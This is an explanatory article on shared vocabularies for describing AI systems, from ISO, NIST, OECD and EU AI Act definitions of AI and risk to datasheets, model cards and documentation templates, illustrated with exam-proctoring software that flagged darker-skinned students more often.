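# Shared vocabularies for describing AI systems: purposes, capabilities and hazards

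## Purposes, capabilities, hazards and harms

A shared vocabulary for artificial intelligence (AI) systems is an agreed set of words, categories or form fields for stating what a system is for, what it can do and how it can cause harm. Governments, researchers, AI companies and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have drawn up such vocabularies. Some are short glossaries, some list hundreds of risks, and some are written as code that a computer can search.

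People want a shared vocabulary because those who write descriptions of AI systems and those who read them often don't know each other. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. They found that researchers, policymakers and companies often use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which they think hinders a coordinated response. Similarly, a university that wants to know which of two products has more faults first has to work out whether the vendors mean the same thing by "fault".

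### What there is to describe

A description of an AI system has to record many separate things, as exam-monitoring software shows. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic product called Proctify, which monitors students by webcam while they sit exams at home. It measures the student's head pose, gaze direction and facial landmarks and passes the measurements to a model that the vendor has trained to spot suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. If the model finds any, an alarm appears on the instructor's screen, and the instructor decides what to do.

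Real products work in much the same way. Respondus Monitor, examined in the University of Louisville study *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), flags events during the exam and gives each student a priority score of low, medium or high, so the teacher can start with the most suspect recordings. Teaching staff at a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) said that remote monitoring now generally means recorded sessions, AI flags and human review, and that this has given them more reviewing to do.

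Six words cover most of what a university, a student or an inspector would want to know about such a product.

| Term | Working definition | In the exam example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What a system is for; its *intended purpose* is the use that its provider declares | Detecting prohibited behaviour during online exams |
| Capability | What a system is able to do, whatever its purpose | Finding a face in a video and following its gaze |
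| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Face detection that fails more often on darker skin |
| Harm | Injury, loss or damage to people, property, rights, society or the environment | An honest student loses exam time or faces an accusation of cheating |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely a false accusation is, taken together with how much it would cost the student |
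| Incident | An event in which an AI system contributed to harm; some definitions also count near misses | The software shuts a particular student out of a particular exam |

A provider chooses an AI system's purpose, but the system has its capabilities whether or not anyone has a use for them, so the two can differ. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, schools and universities may not use systems that infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or movements, except for medical or safety reasons. The *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, allow eye tracking in online exams to check whether a student is looking at forbidden material. If the same system also detects anxiety, the ban applies. Both versions can fairly be called "exam monitoring", so a reader who knows only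 the purpose cannot tell which one is lawful.

Capability labels can be loose too. The Louisville researchers distinguish facial *recognition*, which identifies a person, from facial *detection*, which only establishes that a face is there. Golpayegani and colleagues record Proctify's capability as facial recognition, but their description mentions head pose, gaze and landmarks, not matching a face to a name.

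Hazard, harm and risk are harder to keep separate, because everyday speech uses "risk" for all of them. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of harm with its severity (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). ISO's risk-management vocabulary defines risk more broadly, to include good effects as well as bad. Golpayegani and colleagues list Proctify's inaccuracy on darker skin as a risk, but safety engineers would call it a hazard.

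The Louisville study shows why the distinction matters. The researchers collected the software's reports on 357 students in four courses in autumn 2020 and used photographs to group the students by skin tone. Students with darker skin received an average of 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for those with medium skin tones and 1.19 for those with lighter skin. On average, the software detected the faces of darker-skinned students for 78% of the exam, compared with 87% for the medium group and 92% for the lighter group. The researchers watched the 298 recordings still available and found no significant difference between the groups in behaviour that looked like cheating. This is good evidence of a hazard, although the study covered only one version of one product and the darker group had only 41 students.

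The study is much weaker evidence about risk. The researchers did not collect information on whether instructors treated anyone unfairly because of the flags, and university records showed that staff had used the software's output as supporting evidence in only three cases of alleged cheating. The study therefore measures the hazard but not the probability of a false accusation. The researchers argue, though, that the extra scrutiny is itself stressful and can lower a student's performance. If stress counts as a harm, a good deal of harm had already happened by the end of the exam.

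Definitions alone do not settle which harms count. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm and have only recently begun to include some psychological harm. They also ask who should decide which hazards belong in an assessment, since some researchers on advanced AI count only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An assessment limited to harms on that scale would leave out a false flag in a biology exam.

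The case of Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, suggests that an incident can be hard to recognise, even though it is a dated event and so ought to be the easiest of the six to identify. During the pandemic the monitoring program Proctorio sometimes ejected Pocornie from exams with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*. She suspected that the cause was her skin colour. In an interim ruling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took her side, citing research in which facial recognition performed worse on darker skin. Its final ruling rejected her claim about the software, as Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* recounts. The university had shown that the login problems had other causes, including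 a poor internet connection and the student's glasses. The Institute did find discrimination in the university's handling of the complaint, which had waited seven months.

If losing access to an exam counts as harm, the case is an incident, because the software contributed to that harm whatever the reason it could not detect her face. But a person keeping a list of incidents of *discrimination by software* would have added the case after the interim ruling and removed it after the final one.

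### Terminologies, taxonomies, ontologies and templates

A terminology is a set of words with agreed definitions. It can give a vendor and a university the same definition of "hazard" without listing any hazards.

A taxonomy is a set of categories, usually arranged in levels, for sorting cases. Slattery and colleagues built two for their collection of risks. One has seven areas of effect, including discrimination and privacy violations, and the face-detection fault would fit under discrimination. The other sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The fault is harder to place in this second taxonomy because the false flags appear after deployment, but someone who traced them to a poor set of training photographs could argue that the risk arose before deployment.

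In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable model of concepts and the relations between them. A taxonomy lacks those relations. The AI Risk Ontology of Golpayegani and colleagues defines 56 kinds of thing and 61 kinds of link, including those that connect a system to its purposes, capabilities and risks. If enough systems were coded this way, a regulator could search for every product in education that carries a given risk for students.

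The same researchers keep their taxonomy in a separate file of 402 entries, including 118 purposes and 32 capabilities. They began with a single model and split it during the drafting of the AI Act, when the main concepts stayed stable but new sub-categories kept appearing. They did not try to make the taxonomy complete. They write that an exhaustive list everyone agreed on was impractical, partly because so many interested parties would have to consent to it.

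A documentation template is a form with fixed fields that a developer fills in about a dataset, a model or a system. The best known is the model card, a short structured document about one trained model. *AI Cards* uses a template to describe the exam-monitoring example, with entries for the organisation that uses the system, the degree of automation and the people subject to it. Those people include the student and any "other occupant" of the room, such as a flatmate who walks past the camera. A developer thinking only about purpose might well overlook the flatmate. Omissions are also easier to notice in a form than in a free-form description, because a missing entry leaves a blank field.

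Forms, terminologies, taxonomies and ontologies often appear together. A form may take its field names from a terminology and its permitted answers from a taxonomy, and an ontology can store the result.

### Describing, counting and triggering a duty

People use these vocabularies to describe one system to someone who has to use or check it, to compare or count many systems or events, and to define when a legal duty applies. A term that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for another, and "cheating detection" is a good test case.

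As a description for a teacher, it is adequate. The teacher learns roughly what the product is for and can ask about the rest.

The label "cheating detected" is nearly useless for counting cases of cheating. Respondus Monitor flags a missing face or a second person in view, but also a dropped internet connection or a low video frame rate, so a total across courses would mix technical faults with suspected cheating. The priority scores don't follow what a human reviewer sees either. The Louisville researchers picked out 12 recordings with signs of possible cheating, and the software had scored eight of them as low priority. Twelve recordings are too few to establish an error rate, but they are reason enough not to treat the number of "cheating detected" results as a measure of how much cheating occurred.

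In law the phrase is too broad. The AI Act places extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, and one entry on its list covers systems intended for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw the boundary with examples:

- Software that watches students for cheating during an exam is high-risk, whether the exam takes place online or in a hall.
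- Software that checks homework for plagiarism falls outside the entry, because students do homework unsupervised and the check comes after they have handed it in.
- Software that a human supervisor uses to confirm or dismiss a suspicion about one student falls within the entry but qualifies for an exemption, since it only refines a judgement that a person has already made.

All three detect cheating, and the last may even use the same analysis of keystrokes and mouse movements as the first. They differ in law by their intended purpose, which the Commission treats as the only relevant test for whether a system falls under an entry on the list. A vendor cannot take a system out of the category just by adding a human reviewer. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the duties will not apply to such stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

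The legal phrase "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" is a poor description because it covers facial recognition, keystroke analysis, screen monitoring and audio recording. Some of these products have a camera that could lose track of darker faces, a hazard that cannot arise in a product that only logs typing. An inspector who knows the legal category knows which duties apply, but still has to find out what could go wrong.

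Legal wording also leaves gaps. The Commission reads the ban on inferring emotions as covering intentions too. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary, points out that the Act does not define intention, so it is unclear whether the ban covers tools that claim to detect cheating from eye movements. On one reading, such a tool infers a student's intention to cheat.

A broad definition of "incident" helps researchers but may burden companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential danger. If the software ejects a student who gets back in within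 a minute and finishes on time, a researcher looking for early signs of a fault would want that event recorded. A vendor legally required to report every incident would have reason to prefer the narrower definition.

### The dispute over fixed labels

Supporters of uniform labels argue that oversight is impossible without them, because an inspector cannot check a claim whose words have no settled meaning and nobody can count events that each company names in its own way. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article on its definitions, treats standardising what counts as an incident or a hazard as the first step. Critics reply that labels also steer attention, and that people who work from a list tend not to look for problems beyond it. They can point to the exam software, whose 2020 report to instructors had a label for a face missing from the frame but none for a detector that lost some students'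 faces more often than others'. The Louisville researchers found that pattern by sorting photographs by hand. Supporters can answer that the fault now has a name, and that Golpayegani and colleagues' description of Proctify has an entry for it. In the critics' view, that entry was possible only because somebody had looked for a problem that did not yet have a label.

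## The case for standard terms: ISO, NIST and OECD definitions

Standards bodies argue for agreed definitions partly because they make trade easier. A vendor that sells exam-monitoring software in thirty countries would rather describe it once than work with thirty national definitions of "AI system". World Trade Organization rules ask governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a definition that engineers agree on in committee can end up in national law. A law that regulates "AI systems" without a usable definition leaves companies unsure whether it applies to them.

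Testing needs agreed words too. Two laboratories that test the same face detector will report different error rates if one counts every missed face as an error and the other counts only false alarms. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation, sorts topics by how ready they are for standardisation. It places terminology and taxonomy in the top group, as "urgently needed" and ready now. Energy use needs more scientific work first, and interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) needs a great deal more. This order makes sense because people can agree on what to call something before they can measure or explain it.

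### How a term becomes a standard

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. It works on computing standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and their joint subcommittee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO defines a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus here means that no important party sustains its opposition on a substantive issue, so it doesn't require unanimity.

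A new standard or amendment starts as a proposal, and the national bodies decide whether the work is worth doing. Experts in a working group write drafts, and the committee comments on them until it considers the text ready for a wider vote, called the enquiry. Each national body then has twelve weeks to vote and send comments. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, a final vote follows before publication. Governments have no special place in this process, and NIST notes that in the American system public agencies are one set of stakeholders among many.

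ISO/IEC 22989:2022, SC 42's main vocabulary, defines more than a hundred terms about AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language and computer vision. The definitions refer to one another by number, so a reader can replace a term with its definition and work back to the basic terms. This makes the vocabulary precise, but changing the definition of "AI system" would alter the meaning of every entry that depends on it.

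ISO and IEC published the vocabulary four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it had no entry for "large language model" or "prompt". The draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) adds both, along with 15 other numbered definitions. It defines "generative AI" as a field of research and development, and calls the thing that writes an essay a "generative AI system". It says a large language model has "a large number of parameters" but gives no figure. "Transformer", the design behind most chatbots, has two entries. The first covers any neural network that uses a certain mechanism for weighing the parts of its input against each other, and the second covers only networks with both an encoder and a decoder. Many current chatbots have no encoder, so they are transformers only under the first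 entry.

National bodies voted on the draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025. It is still unpublished, and a catalogue entry for the European version gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. On that timetable, ISO's vocabulary will have gone more than four and a half years without a definition of a large language model.

NIST lists "trailing the technology" among the ways AI standards differ from many others. Defenders of the process can reply that a definition that changed with every product release would be useless in a contract, and that a slow vote gives objectors time to be heard. NIST is nevertheless trying to speed up the process with "Zero Drafts", which it writes with public comment and then submits to the formal process at an advanced stage. It proposed four topics, including terms for the parts of AI systems and the people around them, but went ahead with two others,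 testing and a template for documenting datasets and models.

### Which systems count as AI

ISO's definition of an AI system is the broadest of the main ones. It covers any engineered system that produces outputs, such as forecasts, content or decisions, for objectives that humans define. The definition in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, is nearly as broad, but it adds that the outputs influence real or virtual environments.

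The definition in the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is narrower in two ways. It lists only predictions, recommendations and decisions, without the "such as" that leaves ISO's and NIST's lists open. It also describes AI systems as using automated analysis to turn what they perceive into models, and then using those models to work out options.

The central requirement of the OECD's 2024 definition is that an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, which helps the definition cover a language model whose developers never wrote down most of what it does. The EU's AI Act follows the OECD's wording closely, and its preamble adds that the definition should not cover systems that merely carry out rules written by people.

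Three exam products show where the definitions part. The entries follow the wording, and a regulator or court might read some of them differently.

| Product | ISO | NIST | US statute | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that flags any exam finished in under ten minutes, by a rule that a person wrote | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| Webcam monitor with a trained model that spots suspicious behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
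| Chatbot that writes practice essays | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether the chatbot counts as an AI system under the US statute, because an essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A lawyer could argue that it does because a language model predicts one word after another, though that describes how the model works better than what it produces. The ten-minute rule matters more in practice, because much ordinary software works that way. If a university asks vendors to declare all their "AI systems" without saying whose definition it means, two honest vendors with identical products can give opposite answers.

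NIST concludes from its comparison, which leaves out the EU, that "there is no perfectly crisp, clean distinction" between AI and other software. That makes a single definition less likely, but it doesn't weaken the case for stating which definition applies. The product in the middle row is an AI system under every definition, and most products that worry regulators are more like it than like the ten-minute rule.

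### Two meanings of risk

ISO's vocabulary, ISO 31073, defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and includes good effects as well as bad. The AI Act uses the safety engineers' definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. NIST's framework falls somewhere between the two, combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences, which can be positive or negative.

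The difference affects where a company starts looking for risks. Under ISO's definition, the vendor of an exam monitor starts from its own objectives, such as keeping its customers. Risk in this sense includes welcome outcomes, such as the chance that more universities than expected renew their contracts. A false accusation against a student is a risk to the extent that it affects the vendor's objectives, perhaps through a lawsuit or a cancelled contract. Under the Act, the vendor of a high-risk system has to look for dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a false accusation counts even if no customer complains.

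ISO's definition lets a company choose whether to make protecting students one of its objectives, a choice the Act does not allow. ISO's supporters can fairly say that the definition suits a business that has to weigh gains against losses. A vendor that already keeps an ISO-style list of risks can reuse much of it, provided it marks which entries concern harm to people and adds the harms that cause the company no loss.

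A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not establish that a company complies with the EU AI Act. The Act gives legal weight to *harmonised* standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the duties it covers.

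CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, missed the Commission's first deadline for these standards, April 2025. They did not release the first major draft, on quality management, for public comment until that October. The Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

Europe uses two definitions of an AI system, one in a standard and one in law. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in 2023, and ISO/IEC's draft amendment is going through the international and European procedures in parallel. The vendor's ten-minute rule therefore counts as an AI system under the standard but not under the law.

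### Safety, security and alignment

NIST also published a glossary in 2023, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, which collects definitions from existing literature. It often gives several for one term and does not try to reconcile them. This makes it little use to someone drafting a contract, who needs one meaning, but it helps an engineer and a lawyer notice that they may be using the same word differently.

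NIST's framework, for example, treats "safety" and "security" as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. Roughly, safety concerns harm from any cause, while security concerns attackers. No attacker caused the fault that made exam software lose track of darker-skinned students' faces, so a programme devoted only to security could overlook it.

The British and American governments have recently removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI bodies. In 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, not on freedom of speech. The United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST then renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations it had founded two years earlier, the NIST AI Consortium,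 explaining that the group had broader goals, with a focus on innovation and adoption. Supporters of the new names think they describe the work more accurately, while critics fear that work on accidents and unfair treatment will lose priority.

ISO/IEC's draft describes "AI alignment" very broadly, as the effort to make a system's use and outcomes fit human values and expectations. "Safety alignment" is the part that builds in safeguards. Many researchers use "alignment" more narrowly, for whether a model is trying to do what its developers or users want. A model that does exactly what a fraudster asks may be perfectly aligned with its user in the narrow sense, but the outcome is a failure of alignment in ISO's sense. The draft does not settle whose values count when people disagree. The passage is in an explanatory chapter rather than among the numbered definitions, so other entries cannot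 build on it in the usual way.

### Super Intelligence by executive order

President Donald Trump changed a more basic term by executive order on 29 September 2026. *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (Executive Order 14434, White House, 2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the order covers new correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

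The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (SI) but keeps the 2020 statute's definition. The US government's new term therefore covers even a webcam program that only judges whether a student is looking at the screen.

The White House argues that "artificial intelligence", the name the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, undersells the technology. Trump's order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), says that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It says they also amplify human ingenuity and open up new forms of creativity, though the statute from which it takes its definition doesn't mention creating anything. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that "artificial intelligence" implies tools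 that merely copy human thinking, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump also complains that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, on whether to use "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The poll did not include an option to keep the old term. Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order, although Trump posted pages that also bore the signatures of six technology executives, including those of Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

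*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the chosen name already had a meaning. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which would stop companies from building such an intellect but, in the order's sense of the word, would also outlaw the webcam program. A technical committee would probably have objected to giving an established term a second, much wider meaning, since standard vocabularies exist largely to prevent this.

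Agencies have carried out the order quickly but unevenly. By the next day, NIST had updated its main AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the department extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but left legal language and historical records unchanged. At NASA, senior officials pressed staff to speed up changes that extended to the agency's digital systems, and some employees were worried, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026). During a nationwide halt to flights in November, a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, about a possible AI error, and he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026), in *Does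 the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, allows that Mullin may have been half joking.

Giella found that by early December officials were mostly complying, but both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" were still appearing. A State Department page calls one programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects on one of its lists have "AI" in their names. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) referred to the agency's centre for AI standards as "CAISSI", which contains both "AI" and "SI".

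Because of the split, anyone who searches federal documents now needs both terms. On its *artificial intelligence* page, which tags its computer-security publications by topic, NIST notes that many earlier ones use the older term. Wiley warns of wider problems if federal language diverges from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey also sees a terminology problem for the people who run such programmes, even though the legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST experts contribute to an ISO vocabulary that still has "artificial intelligence" in its title. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

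The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI and to consider changes to the existing definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November. No proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately. Only Congress can put a new definition into the statute. According to Giella, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told followers that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence in the older sense.

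## The case for standard forms: model cards and their successors

An agreed definition of "intended purpose" doesn't oblige a vendor to state what its product is for. Supporters of standard forms want developers to answer the same questions under the same headings, so that a university choosing between two exam-monitoring systems can compare the answers. A vendor that has never tested its product on people with darker skin would then have to say so or leave a visible gap.

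### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a document listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because a small imperfection in a capacitor may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another. Machine learning had no equivalent, although a flaw in a dataset can affect every model trained on it.

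Their datasheet has more than fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- **Motivation:** why the creators made it, and who paid.
- **Composition:** what it contains, including known errors and any groups of people it identifies.
- **Collection process:** how the creators obtained the data, and whether the people in it consented.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what they changed, and whether they kept the raw version.
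- **Uses:** which tasks it suits, and which it does not.
- **Distribution:** who can have it, and on what terms.
- **Maintenance:** who corrects mistakes, and what happens to old versions.

The datasheet is meant to help its author as well as its readers. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating datasheets because a creator who doesn't answer the questions personally isn't prompted to think about them.

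The researchers tested the questions on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the stages of the work. They also reworded questions that invited a yes or no. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for facts that would help a reader judge. They published no count of skipped questions, so the evidence is informal, but it suggests that a form's layout affects how much people disclose.

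Later writers have mostly built on these questions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few more about security, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that organisations should require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registries.

### The model card

Gebru was also among the researchers who applied the idea to trained models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

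1. **Model details:** developer, date, version, type, licence and an address for questions.
2. **Intended use:** the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. **Factors:** groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance.
4. **Metrics:** the measures of performance, and why the developers chose them.
5. **Evaluation data:** the datasets used for testing.
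6. **Training data:** the same details where possible, or a basic outline if the data are secret.
7. **Quantitative analyses:** the results, broken down by factor and by combinations of factors.
8. **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them.
9. **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

The seventh section was the main novelty. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Gebru later tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women reached 33%.

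A single overall error rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a vendor tests a face detector on 900 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. If it misses 1% of the lighter faces and 20% of the darker ones, it misses 29 of the 1,000 faces, and the vendor can truthfully advertise an error rate of 2.9%.

Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of refusing to hire them. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. A model can similarly do fairly well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall, but badly on darker-skinned women.

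Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. One describes a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and the researchers suggest that further training on pictures of older men might help. The card has no results by skin type because the photographs weren't labelled for it, and it lists this omission among its caveats.

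The other card compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for "toxicity". The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Both sets of results use the same test and measure, so a reader can quickly see the improvement.

Cards from different developers are harder to compare, because Mitchell and colleagues let developers adapt the sections and choose their own groups, measures and test data. Two accurate cards can therefore contain no comparable figures. Mitchell and colleagues also doubted that the cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or not. A developer could fill in all nine sections truthfully after picking a test on which the model happens to do well. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

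### Cards in practice

Model cards spread widely through Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The site held about 2.3 million models in December 2025, though roughly a third had no card. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) looked for a link between the quality of a card and the number of downloads. The two NIST researchers ranked cards by how many words each shared with an early version of NIST's template, then compared that ranking with the ranking by downloads. The correlation was 0.31 in a sample of 16 cards and 0.33 in a sample of 92, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the most downloaded models, it was −0.04.

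This is weak support for the claim that good cards help people reuse models. The samples are small, and developers of popular models may put more effort into their cards. Shared words are also a poor measure of quality. The two most frequent words across all the cards were "information" and "needed", probably because many developers never replace "More Information Needed", the placeholder in Hugging Face's blank template. Even an empty card shares words such as "training", "evaluation" and "limitations" with NIST's template.

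Some researchers hope that language models can fill in the forms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, built a test from 2,541 sets of documents, each containing a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. They had language models write cards from the papers alone and found a trade-off between completing the fields and staying faithful to the source. Better models may reduce the errors, but Gebru and colleagues' objection would still apply, because a developer who lets a program fill in the form skips the reflection that was half its purpose.

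### From model cards to system cards

A chatbot combines a trained model with standing instructions from the company that runs it, filters on what goes in and out, and sometimes a web browser or other tools. Developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a more comprehensive successor to the model card. System cards still deal mostly with the model, but they can also cover the safeguards around it.

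Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, shows how far the format had moved from the 2018 original. Its roughly 120 pages include chapters on safeguards, the models' behaviour when they operate a computer, signs of hidden goals, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Another chapter covers the possible welfare of the model, for which the 2018 card had no heading. Anthropic wrote the card but drew on tests by outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

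No standard sets the headings of a system card, so a company can add a chapter as soon as its staff think a subject matters. It can also drop a chapter or change a test between releases. To compare the hacking ability of two companies' models, a reader must first work out whether the companies ran the same tests. The freedom to add chapters also didn't ensure that the cards covered every troubling behaviour early.

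### The EU's confidential form

The EU's model documentation form is much closer to a questionnaire. It is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The form has entries for the provider's name and the model's release date, architecture, size, licence, intended and acceptable uses, training process, data sources, and use of computing power and energy.

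The form marks each entry with the readers entitled to it: the AI Office (the Commission's own AI regulator), national authorities, or companies that build the model into their products. A company that uses the model in an exam product, for example, is entitled to know what inputs the model accepts but not how much computing power was used to train it. The authorities have to request their part. The code encourages model developers to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require them to.

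Software companies have also urged NIST to separate audiences. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments* (2025), from a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, propose broad access for regulators, technical information for business partners and a plain-language overview for the public. BSA argues that details of how a company cleaned its data would be of little use to ordinary readers but could help competitors and attackers. That is reasonable for many technical details, but a student accused of cheating, as a member of the public, would get only the overview, even if the error rate for people like her appeared only in the fuller version.

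### NIST's template, field by field

NIST's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out one template for datasets and another for models. The initial public draft appeared in July 2026 as one of NIST's Zero Drafts, and using the templates would be voluntary.

The model template has eight main sections, which NIST calls root fields. The draft also contains a default profile, a more detailed and stricter version that NIST expects to suit many developers.

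| Root field | What it can contain | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer and whatever else shows which model the document describes | Required | Required |
| 2. Intended use | Tasks, areas of application, known unsuitable uses | Optional | Recommended |
| 3. Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payment, ownership | Optional | Required if outsiders can obtain the model on specific terms; otherwise recommended |
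| 4. Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs, reasons for design choices | Optional | Recommended |
| 5. Training | Methods, settings and data | Optional | Recommended |
| 6. Evaluation | Tests, results, limits, analyses of risk | Optional | Recommended |
| 7. Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, monitoring, incident reports, retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| 8. Governance | Policies and practices the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

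Some fields depend on one another. NIST suggests matching the intended uses in field 2 to the evidence in field 6, so a vendor that lists exam monitoring as an intended use would ideally report tests on exam recordings rather than on photographs of celebrities. It also recommends that any information about training data in field 5 follow the dataset template or point to a document that does. The rights in field 3 concern what other people may do with the model, while field 8, which can look similar, concerns what its developer did.

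To claim conformity, a developer must put information in its designated field, if it has one, and must not put unrelated information in any field. This consistency makes documents easier to search. But the basic template mostly specifies where information goes, without requiring developers to provide it. A document that only identifies a model would conform, because developers can claim conformity without following the recommendations.

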